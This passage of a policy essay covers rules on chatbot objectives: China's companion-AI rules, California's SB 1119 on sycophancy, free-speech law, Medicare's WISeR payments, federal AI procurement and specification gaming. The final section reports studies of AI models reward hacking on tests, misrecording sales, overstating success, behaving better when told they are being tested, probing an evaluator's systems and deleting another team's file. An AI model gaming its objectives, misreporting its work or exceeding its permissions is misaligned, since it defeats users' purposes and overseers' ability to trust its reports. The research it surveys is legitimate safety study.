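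These dilemmas are also rare. Cars more often distribute risk in ordinary driving, such as when a car moves away from a truck and closer to a cyclist. All harm is still avoidable at that point, so the second and third rules don't clearly apply, and the first doesn't specify whose risk to reduce.

Another provision covers situations in which a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law. The vehicle must put itself in a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. A human technical supervisor can then approve another maneuver. A constraint is much easier to program when the law also specifies what to do if the system can't otherwise satisfy it.

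### China's ban on dependence as a goal

The limits so far leave a company free to choose its objective. A legislature can go further and forbid certain objectives.

China did this in its rules on AI services that simulate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Chen (2026) reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that five government departments issued the rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026. The rules cover companion chatbots but exclude customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction.

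City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that Articles 10 and 8 both address dependence. Article 10 is a test of purpose, under which providers may not make it a service goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or induce addiction and dependence. Article 8, which is mainly a test of effect, prohibits catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships.

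Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead translates the first provision as a rule that providers "must not design services to" do these things. This wording focuses on the product, whereas under the wording "service goals", a business plan might be enough to show a violation.

Few companies would write "maximize dependence" in either place. They would more likely maximize the chance that a user returns tomorrow, which may also produce dependence. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), published in a Chinese social science journal, describes catering to users as a deliberate design choice that makes them stay longer and come back more often. On this view, an engagement objective could violate Article 10, although the article doesn't mention engagement. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers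 at the firm Han Kun, interprets the rules as targeting manipulation, not emotional expression as such. A company could argue that a chatbot people enjoy isn't manipulating them.

The rules also include limits that are easier to check:

- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.
- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep talking to delay the exit.

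Providers must submit a safety assessment before any launch and for larger services. The assessment's listed topics include how long people use the service, but not what the company trained the system to maximize. Xin Yanyan, a researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), said that governance principles still need to become "executable and auditable technical code".

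The general principles of the Chinese rules give development and safety equal standing. 董 and 汪 support this balance in most cases but want safety to take strict priority when the two are irreconcilable. They also want the rules to distinguish between the company that runs a chatbot and the one that supplies its underlying model. Without that distinction, it is unclear who would be responsible for a tendency to flatter that the model acquired before the chatbot company bought access to it.

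### What survived in California's SB 1119

California's legislature considered a more explicit rule about engagement. It targeted sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Companion chatbots* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI systems endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior by users 49% more often than people did. Users also trusted sycophantic systems more and wanted to keep using them, so a company that maximizes engagement has a reason not to fix the problem.

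The version of SB 1119 that the committee analyzed, dated June 25, 2026, defined a response as "sycophantic" if it affirmed what a user liked or wanted "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A response was "excessively sycophantic" if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. That version would have required companies to prevent excessively sycophantic responses to children.

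Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the definition subjective and the word pejorative. They asked for a ban on "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said the rule was too vague for anyone to comply with and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The opponents largely got what they asked for. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, and the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), contains neither definition. It requires companies that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviors. With a child, the chatbot should not:

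- use "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context"
- encourage reliance on it for emotional support
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to return frequently
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship
- ask for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

The law also limits engagement directly. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory off. Only a parent can change these settings. In the earlier notation, the time limits are a constraint *c(a) ≤ b*, and the company may still maximize engagement within them. Adults are covered only if the company applies the children's rules to everyone instead of determining users' ages.

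The phrase "dark pattern" also survived, defined by a design's "substantial effect" on autonomy. But the final law bans dark patterns only in the design of safety features and controls, not in a chatbot's conversation in general. For example, a company may not hide the parental settings.

The main duties begin on July 1, 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how courts will interpret them. A California Senate press release from the bill's author describes the law as covering manipulative outputs that "tend to foster reliance". The statute refers to "encouraging" reliance, which is narrower because a warm and attentive chatbot may foster reliance without encouraging it.

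### Proving purpose, effect or conduct

The Chinese rules and the two versions of SB 1119 would require a regulator to prove different things.

| Test | What the regulator must show | Useful evidence | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company aimed at dependence or engagement | Training objectives, design documents, the metrics behind launch decisions, staff bonuses | Harm that nobody intended |
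| Effect | The system caused dependence or engagement | Experiments comparing versions, usage records | Harm that is slow or hard to measure |
| Conduct | The system did something on the list, and the company's precautions were inadequate | Transcripts, test results, records of safeguards | Harmful behavior that isn't on the list |

A purpose test works best when a regulator can demand internal records. If a company rejected a less flattering model because daily use fell, that decision would be strong evidence of its purpose. But sycophancy often arises by accident. Human raters prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can produce a sycophantic model even when everyone at the company wanted a helpful assistant. A company can also disguise its engagement metric by calling it "user satisfaction".

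An effect test covers accidental harm, but it requires the regulator to prove causation. People who spend all evening with a chatbot may have been lonely before they found it. The best evidence would be an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions. Suppose 5% of users become dependent on one version and 6% on another. Researchers would need about 8,100 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. A large company could run this test in a week or two if signs of dependence appeared quickly, but a regulator would need the company's help.

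China's Article 8 may be even harder to enforce, because it appears to require excessive catering, dependence and damage to real relationships, as well as a link among the three. The June version of SB 1119 would have been easier to use, since either purpose or effect was enough. But almost any validation that users like will increase engagement, so the effect test could have covered ordinary encouragement. The requirement of impaired autonomy was supposed to exclude those cases, but it would have been the hardest part to prove.

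The EU's AI Act also uses both tests. It bans certain manipulative techniques that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior, if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. As in California's June definition, good intentions alone don't exempt a company.

The final version of SB 1119 defines a violation by conduct, but purpose can raise the penalty and effect limits who can sue. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A child's family can sue only if the child suffered actual harm.

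A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring $50 million in penalties. In China, if no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000. That maximum applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. Chinese authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut the service down, which a large company would probably fear much more than the fine.

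### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that tells a private company what its system may optimize could violate the First Amendment. The main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws restricting how social media platforms remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court returned both cases to lower courts for fuller analysis. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state can't interfere with those choices merely to achieve a mix of speech it prefers.

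A platform can apply its content standards through its ranking objective. If it gives less weight to posts it considers hateful, a law that changes this weight changes the platform's message. The same objection applies to laws that set objectives for chatbots, because a developer that trains a model to be blunt or gentle is deciding how the model talks. Users may also have a right to hear what the model says.

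People worry about letting governments choose the objective because the authority used to protect users' health can also be used to control political speech. In China's rules, the article that prohibits inducing dependence also prohibits content that contradicts "core socialist values".

The majority in *Moody* did not consider whether constitutional protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behavior, without regard to any independent standards for content. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that this protection may weaken as software takes over choices that people would otherwise make. An objective that maximizes only time spent is the clearest candidate for an exception.

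A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving minors feeds personalized with information about them unless a parent consents. The law restricts this method regardless of its purpose or effect. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block this part of the law. It said that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on how it works, and that the industry group NetChoice had not shown that the rule was unconstitutional in enough cases. The court did block a provision requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, because that provision regulated particular content.

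The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes another Ninth Circuit decision, from 2026, about a state law on designing online services for children. The court rejected the argument that the whole law unconstitutionally restricts content, but parts of it remain blocked on free-speech and vagueness grounds.

These decisions put legislatures in a difficult position. The final list in SB 1119 is more specific than the June definition, which makes it less open to a vagueness challenge. But several items restrict what a chatbot can say, such as a claim that it is conscious, so the list looks more like a regulation of content. A rule against maximizing engagement would regulate how a company builds its product rather than what the chatbot says. The definition that legislators dropped may therefore have been more open to a vagueness challenge but less open to one based on content. The phrase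 "disproportionate to the context" could still be too vague.

### Replies to the objection

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that a chatbot isn't a speaker. Its staff rely on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says AI has no more free-speech rights than a toaster, though restricting it may violate people's rights. They add that a language model generates words one at a time rather than delivering a message someone wrote in advance. They conclude that, until a court with authority rules otherwise, the state can restrict an AI system that operates on its own.

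This reply is strongest for a system whose developer wanted only engagement, and weaker when a developer writes detailed principles and trains a model to follow them. The committee's analysis cites Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who say that a model may convey people's ideas when a small group carefully crafts its speech to reflect their views, though they expect the boundary to be unclear. A company could strengthen its constitutional claim by documenting the values it puts into its chatbot, and the documents would also give regulators the evidence they need for a purpose test.

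Another reply treats the chatbot as a possibly defective product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide after a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and his mother sued its developer, Character.AI, in Florida. In 2025 the judge let the case proceed on a product liability theory. The committee says the judge rejected the company's First Amendment defense, but 段 and colleagues describe the ruling more narrowly. The court declined, at an early stage, to accept that a language model's output is automatically protected, and it allowed claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed the question.

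States also have more leeway to protect children and to regulate advertising. Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, and a state can usually require a company to disclose plain facts, such as that a chatbot is not human. SB 1119's notices and its limits on targeted advertising should therefore be easier to defend than its ban on excessive flattery. If that ban were extended to adults, it would be even harder to defend, because the state could no longer rely on its interest in protecting children.

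## Setting objectives through contracts and payments

A government has more freedom to decide how a chatbot should talk when it buys the chatbot for its own use than when it regulates chatbots sold to other people. Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied how American cities buy AI, note that governments get most of their AI tools from outside vendors. An agency can therefore decide much of what a system optimizes through what it buys and how it pays, without issuing a rule.

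### Policy made by purchase

American federal agencies usually make rules by publishing a draft, taking public comments and responding to the main points, a procedure called notice and comment. The law exempts rules about contracts, grants and benefits. The federal health department generally used the procedure for these rules anyway until it dropped that policy in 2025, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

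Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that buying a machine-learning system can settle a policy question that officials never discussed. One of their examples is software that helps judges with sentencing by estimating who will reoffend. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so software that ignores gender tends to overestimate women's risk, but including gender can give a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, the evidence suggested that a state government had left the vendor to decide whether to include gender.

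Administrative law requires agencies to reason openly about substantive decisions and not to make them arbitrarily. An agency that treats an AI system as an ordinary purchase may not realize that it has made such a decision. *Procurement as Policy* proposes two remedies: "political visibility", which lets the public and elected officials see the choice, and "contestable design", which exposes the settings that depend on values and keeps people involved as the system changes.

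Other writers see purchasing as an opportunity. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls it the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. A contract can cover one task in detail, take effect sooner than a rule, and end if the system fails.

These advantages depend on what the buyer asks for. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* also favors using procurement to regulate AI, but notes that under the rules, even information technology contracts generally went to the lowest qualified bidder until December 2018. Canceling a contract is harder once staff rely on the system, and officials won't know they should cancel unless they can see how well it works.

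An agency could get most of the benefits of both approaches by publishing the objective, and its reasons for choosing it, before signing a contract. Medicare published the payment formula for its recent pilot in advance, so the pilot shows how much early publication can achieve.

### How Medicare pays its reviewers

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

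In each state, a technology company reviews requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. Software may approve a request on its own, but a human clinician must review every refusal.

The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) describes the calculation, which in symbols is roughly:

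payment = q × s × [n₁p₁(1 − d₁) + n₂p₂(1 − d₂) + …]

- *nᵢ* is the number of refused requests for treatment *i* that never lead to a paid claim.
- *pᵢ* is the average past payment for claims that include that treatment.
- *dᵢ* is the share of such claims that Medicare's usual contractors already rejected as medically unnecessary.
- *s* is the company's share of the savings.
- *q* is an adjustment for quality.

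Suppose a treatment costs $2,000, the usual contractors rejected 3% of claims, and the company's share is 10%. Before the quality adjustment, the company earns $194 for each lasting refusal and nothing for each approval. It earns the same amount whether the treatment was useless or a doctor gave up on a valid request.

Congress authorized pilots like this one to reduce spending while preserving or improving the quality of care. Apart from *q*, the formula rewards only lower spending, and it uses lasting refusals as a proxy for waste. It weights each treatment by its price, which may have little to do with how much patients need it. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* reports that spending per person on skin substitutes ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, so refusing the same share of requests could be worth far more in Oklahoma than in Ohio.

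The formula also leaves out deterrence. If doctors learn the coverage rules and stop requesting wasteful injections, Medicare saves money but the company is paid for fewer refusals.

The payment formula gives the company an objective, but it doesn't determine what the software maximizes. A company could train its software to predict whether a request meets Medicare's coverage rules, without reference to money. The payment could still influence how high the predicted probability must be before the software approves a request, or how long clinicians spend on each refusal.

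### Safeguards against wrongful refusals

CMS reduces the reward for wrongful refusals. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company can earn only one payment for the same patient, doctor and treatment within 120 days. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year. CMS takes the payment back if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and wins an appeal.

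Taking the money back leaves the company no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the review. If doctors get a quarter of wrongful refusals reversed, the company keeps $194 in three cases out of four. CMS would therefore have to charge it more than $582 for each reversal to make wrongful refusals unprofitable on average.

The quality adjustment could serve as that penalty. It draws on processing times, audits of the companies' decisions, and surveys of doctors and patients. But CMS's request for applications doesn't give the size of the adjustment, the weights of its parts or the companies' share of the savings, so an outsider can't work out whether wrongful refusals are profitable.

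CMS can also demand a corrective plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the program.

### The dispute over WISeR and its first results

According to GAO, the American Medical Association warned CMS of a "clear risk" that companies paid by the volume of services they deny would refuse necessary care to increase savings. Medicare's usual contractors lack this incentive because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

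The health department replies that the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers. CMS also argues that the old system has its own bias, because doctors earn more by providing more treatment. It cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. When Medicare began requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. That is good evidence for advance approval, but little evidence about paying reviewers a share of the savings, which CMS itself calls a "novel payment approach".

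*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) describes a study comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those six states received steroid injections 15% less often than expected and the other targeted treatments nearly 20% less often, though the gap narrowed after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that use of untargeted treatments didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

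The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, because a successful program and a harmful one could both produce these figures.

Between January and March, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies, according to Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS told the company in Washington State that its "denial patterns" raised questions. In published replies, two companies mostly blamed a rushed start. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The letters don't show how individual patients fared.

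### Truth and neutrality as contract terms

WISeR sets an objective through payment. The federal government has also tried to set one for language models by refusing to buy those that don't meet its principles. President Trump ordered this on July 23, 2025, in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order has two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
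- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order criticizes an AI model for changing the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. The only example of a dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which makes the neutrality principle look partisan. The White House budget office left that example out when it restated the principle in December 2025.

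The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to check compliance. Vendors must provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions or the vendor's own bias tests. Contracts should make payment conditional on meeting the requirements. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract, and under the order, the vendor must then pay to remove its system.

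A vendor can therefore meet the minimum mostly by supplying documents, none of which has to show that the model reaches a particular level of truthfulness or neutrality.

### Whether either principle can be measured

An agency can partly measure a model's truthfulness by asking questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. It can also include questions that nobody can answer and check whether the model responds that the answer is unknown. Grading answers doesn't require knowing how the model produced them, so it works even if, as Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, language models have no mechanism for determining what is true. Grading is much harder when experts disagree, which is also when people are most likely to suspect bias.

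As a test of neutrality, the budget office mentions pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might request one speech for a tax cut and another against it, then compare their length and tone. This can reveal unequal treatment, but not whether the treatment should have been equal. If one of two politicians has made more false claims, a truthful model will correct that politician more often and may look biased. The order doesn't specify whether truthfulness or neutrality should take priority when they conflict.

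Violations of the ban on intentionally building in ideological judgments are hard to prove, as with other rules that depend on purpose. A developer that trains a model to refuse racist jokes has built in a judgment, but it and its critics may disagree about whether that judgment is ideological.

Hickok's criticism of enforcement is stronger. The budget office's memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organization and others told the budget office that xAI's Grok violates the order, citing outputs with claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and doubts about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Each agency pays 42 cents for Grok under an 18-month contract signed in September 2025, so agencies could not pressure xAI by withholding payment.

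The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has since weakened the requirement. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had major objections to a draft clause that referred to "unbiased AI principles". The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the phrase has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan judgments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

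The clause also lets the government run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend a model at any time. This addresses part of Hickok's concern about self-evaluation. It also means officials could change what they test for, and so what vendors aim for, without changing the contract.

### Contract clauses compared with statutes

A statute is public, and legislators vote on it openly. Contract terms can be public too, as when CMS published the WISeR formula six months before the pilot began. How a contract works in practice is harder to find out. CMS's warning letters came out only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages from the same lawsuit.

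A contract clause binds only the companies that choose to sell to the government, while a statute can cover every company in a market. A vendor might build a separate government version and leave its public chatbot alone. It might also change one model for everybody because two versions cost more. The purchasing rule would then affect what the public hears without a vote in Congress. A buyer can also press a vendor to drop limits the vendor has set, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

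Agencies can change contract terms quickly. GSA published the first draft of its clause in March 2026 and had a final version by October. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA initially allowed only two weeks for comments on the first draft, outside the usual rulemaking process. The budget office's memo expires after two years unless the office's director extends it.

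Legislators find it harder to change what an agency has started. CMS created WISeR under its general power to test payment models, so it did not need a majority in Congress to pass a statute. It also waived parts of the Medicare statute that might have limited advance approval. Opponents now need a majority in Congress to stop the program.

In May 2026, GAO decided that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO reasoned that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, whose pay could affect the outcome. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) explains that, because of this decision, a repeal resolution could avoid a filibuster in the Senate. In July, senators voted 50–46 against taking up such a resolution.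 In June, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026.

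## How systems and organizations game a stated objective

If a company in Medicare's WISeR pilot refused valid requests in order to be paid more, that would be specification gaming, which means scoring well on a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Nobody has shown that any of the companies does this.

### Gaming, error, fraud and incompleteness

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an AI system's action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. The same test works for an organization, with the people who wrote the rule in place of the developers or users.

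Suppose a law requires a benefits office to decide each claim within 30 days. Several different things can go wrong:

- The law counts days but ignores whether decisions are correct. It is incomplete, and would be even if every clerk were honest.
- A clerk misreads a date and decides a claim on day 33. This is an honest error, and it lowers the office's score.
- The office rejects difficult claims on day 29 and invites people to reapply, which restarts the clock. This is gaming, although every figure the office reports is true.
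- The office backdates its decisions. This is fraud, because the figures are false.

A prosecutor can act against fraud under existing law. Gaming is often legal, so the remedy may be to change the rule.

An AI system may game its objective by finding a shortcut to a high score in training or testing, and an organization may do the same with a metric that a regulator or buyer uses to judge it. The organization's managers can understand the metric's purpose, and a court can punish them for breaking the law. Nobody can fine an AI system, so the remedy is to change its training or its task, or to hold the company behind it responsible.

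### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this happens.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example in a benefits office |
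|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy partly reflects luck, so the highest scores are partly lucky | The clerk with the fewest errors in ten files does worse on the next ten |
| Extremal | The proxy tracks the purpose only within the usual range | Faster decisions help claimants until clerks stop checking records |
| Causal | The proxy accompanies the purpose but doesn't produce it | Accurate offices have tidy files, but tidying the files doesn't improve accuracy |
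| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim exploits the proxy | Clerks reject difficult claims on day 29 |

The regressional variant has a simple formula. If a score is the sum of skill and luck, and the two are independent and normally distributed, then:

expected skill above average = score above average × V_skill ÷ (V_skill + V_luck)

Each *V* is a variance, which measures how much skill or luck differs from person to person. If the two variances are equal, a clerk who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points above average in skill.

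The first three variants can occur even when everyone is honest, so a regulator can't conclude that someone gamed a metric just because it improved while the public ended up worse off.

### From a boat race to o3

In 2016, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points rather than for finishing. The boat went in circles collecting bonus items instead of completing the race (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Rogero's overview comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI.

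The boat's software had no concept of a race, so it could not represent what its designers wanted. Recent language models can often describe what their users want and still do something else. The main early evidence is in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. "Reward hacking" is a common name for specification gaming by AI systems.

METR gave OpenAI's o3 model two sets of programming and AI research tasks. The model gamed the score in 0.7% of runs on the first, broader set and in more than 30% on the second, where it eventually did so in every run of one task. In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program but wrote one that copied the answer the scoring software had already computed. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the second set because o3 could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

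When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each. Rogero lists the results:

| Added instruction | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
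| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With only 20 runs per instruction, chance could explain all of these differences. METR knew of only one case in which a person attempting its tasks had gamed them in a similar way, even though people earned more for higher scores. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### Measurements from 2026

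Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight test settings, some of which resemble ordinary office work. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent can raise its ratings by sending the rating link mostly to friendly customers. Every leading model they tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

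They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practices problems and training reinforces whatever scores well. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others. The training had included many coding problems, so gaming in office work might rise too if developers start training models on office tasks in the same way.

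Newer models show no simple trend in how often they cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, where each task has rules about what the model may do. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to break the rules at least sometimes, and more capable models did not consistently do so more often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's systems and set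 off a security alert.

The newest figures on cheating by AI agents come from a public tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched on December 1, 2026, and that tests each model in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

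These rates cannot be compared across evaluators because each uses its own tasks and definition of cheating. But the wide range within Gray Swan's tracker suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce gaming, at least in tests.

A model that rarely cheats in tests may cheat more often in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative. Adding a line that told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark of agent behavior reduced its cheating rate in that one environment from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

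Rogero cites a study by the research group Transluce that found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

Gaming by an AI system can also benefit the company that sells it. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A public buyer who relied on the benchmark score would overestimate Claude's ability, even if nobody at the vendor had intended this.

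### What reduces gaming by AI systems

Specific instructions seem to reduce gaming more than general ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to avoid the particular shortcut in each setting, and gaming fell for every model except one whose rate was already low. In the sales setting it fell almost to zero. In METR's experiment, the general instruction "do not cheat" made no difference. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Deployers also can't write specific instructions against shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

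Another remedy is to let the system report that a task is impossible. In a data entry setting with a missing file, models often invented an answer. When they could skip the item, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. The option helped less in the coding settings. Offering it takes little effort, though an agency would have to accept more unfinished work.

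Developers can also repair the flaw that a system exploits. METR prefers this to punishing the system whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because punishment may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero reports broad agreement that tests with fewer flaws reduce gaming, but capable models can find new flaws in difficult tasks.

OpenAI reports that in its own workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. This fits the low rate Gray Swan found for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, but neither result shows which change in training was responsible.

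### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen is the best-known case of an organization exploiting a test. Software in its diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. In 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

This was fraud as well as gaming. American law already banned such software, and Volkswagen had told regulators that its cars complied. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States.

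The Regulatory Review separates fraud from "teaching to the test", in which a firm meets the letter of a standard at the expense of its purpose. For example, a carmaker might tune an engine to run cleanly at the speeds used in an emissions test, without installing software to detect the test. The car could pollute more on the road without the company having lied to anyone.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments on board. Two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by factors of roughly 5 to 35, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

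### Kidneys placed out of order

Each organ procurement organization recovers organs from donors in its own territory and offers them to hospitals. In November 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adopted a rule for grading these organizations on how many donors they find and how many organs are transplanted, relative to the number of potential donors. The lowest-ranked organizations can lose their territories.

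An organ counts the same whoever receives it. The national ranking of patients is a side constraint on this objective.

For each donor, software produces a ranked list of patients, and the organization offers the kidney to each in turn. Sometimes it abandons the list and offers the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept, and the hospital can give it to any of its patients. According to OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, this generally violates the network's policies and deprives patients of an organ they had been matched with. A New York Times investigation carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places further down the list.

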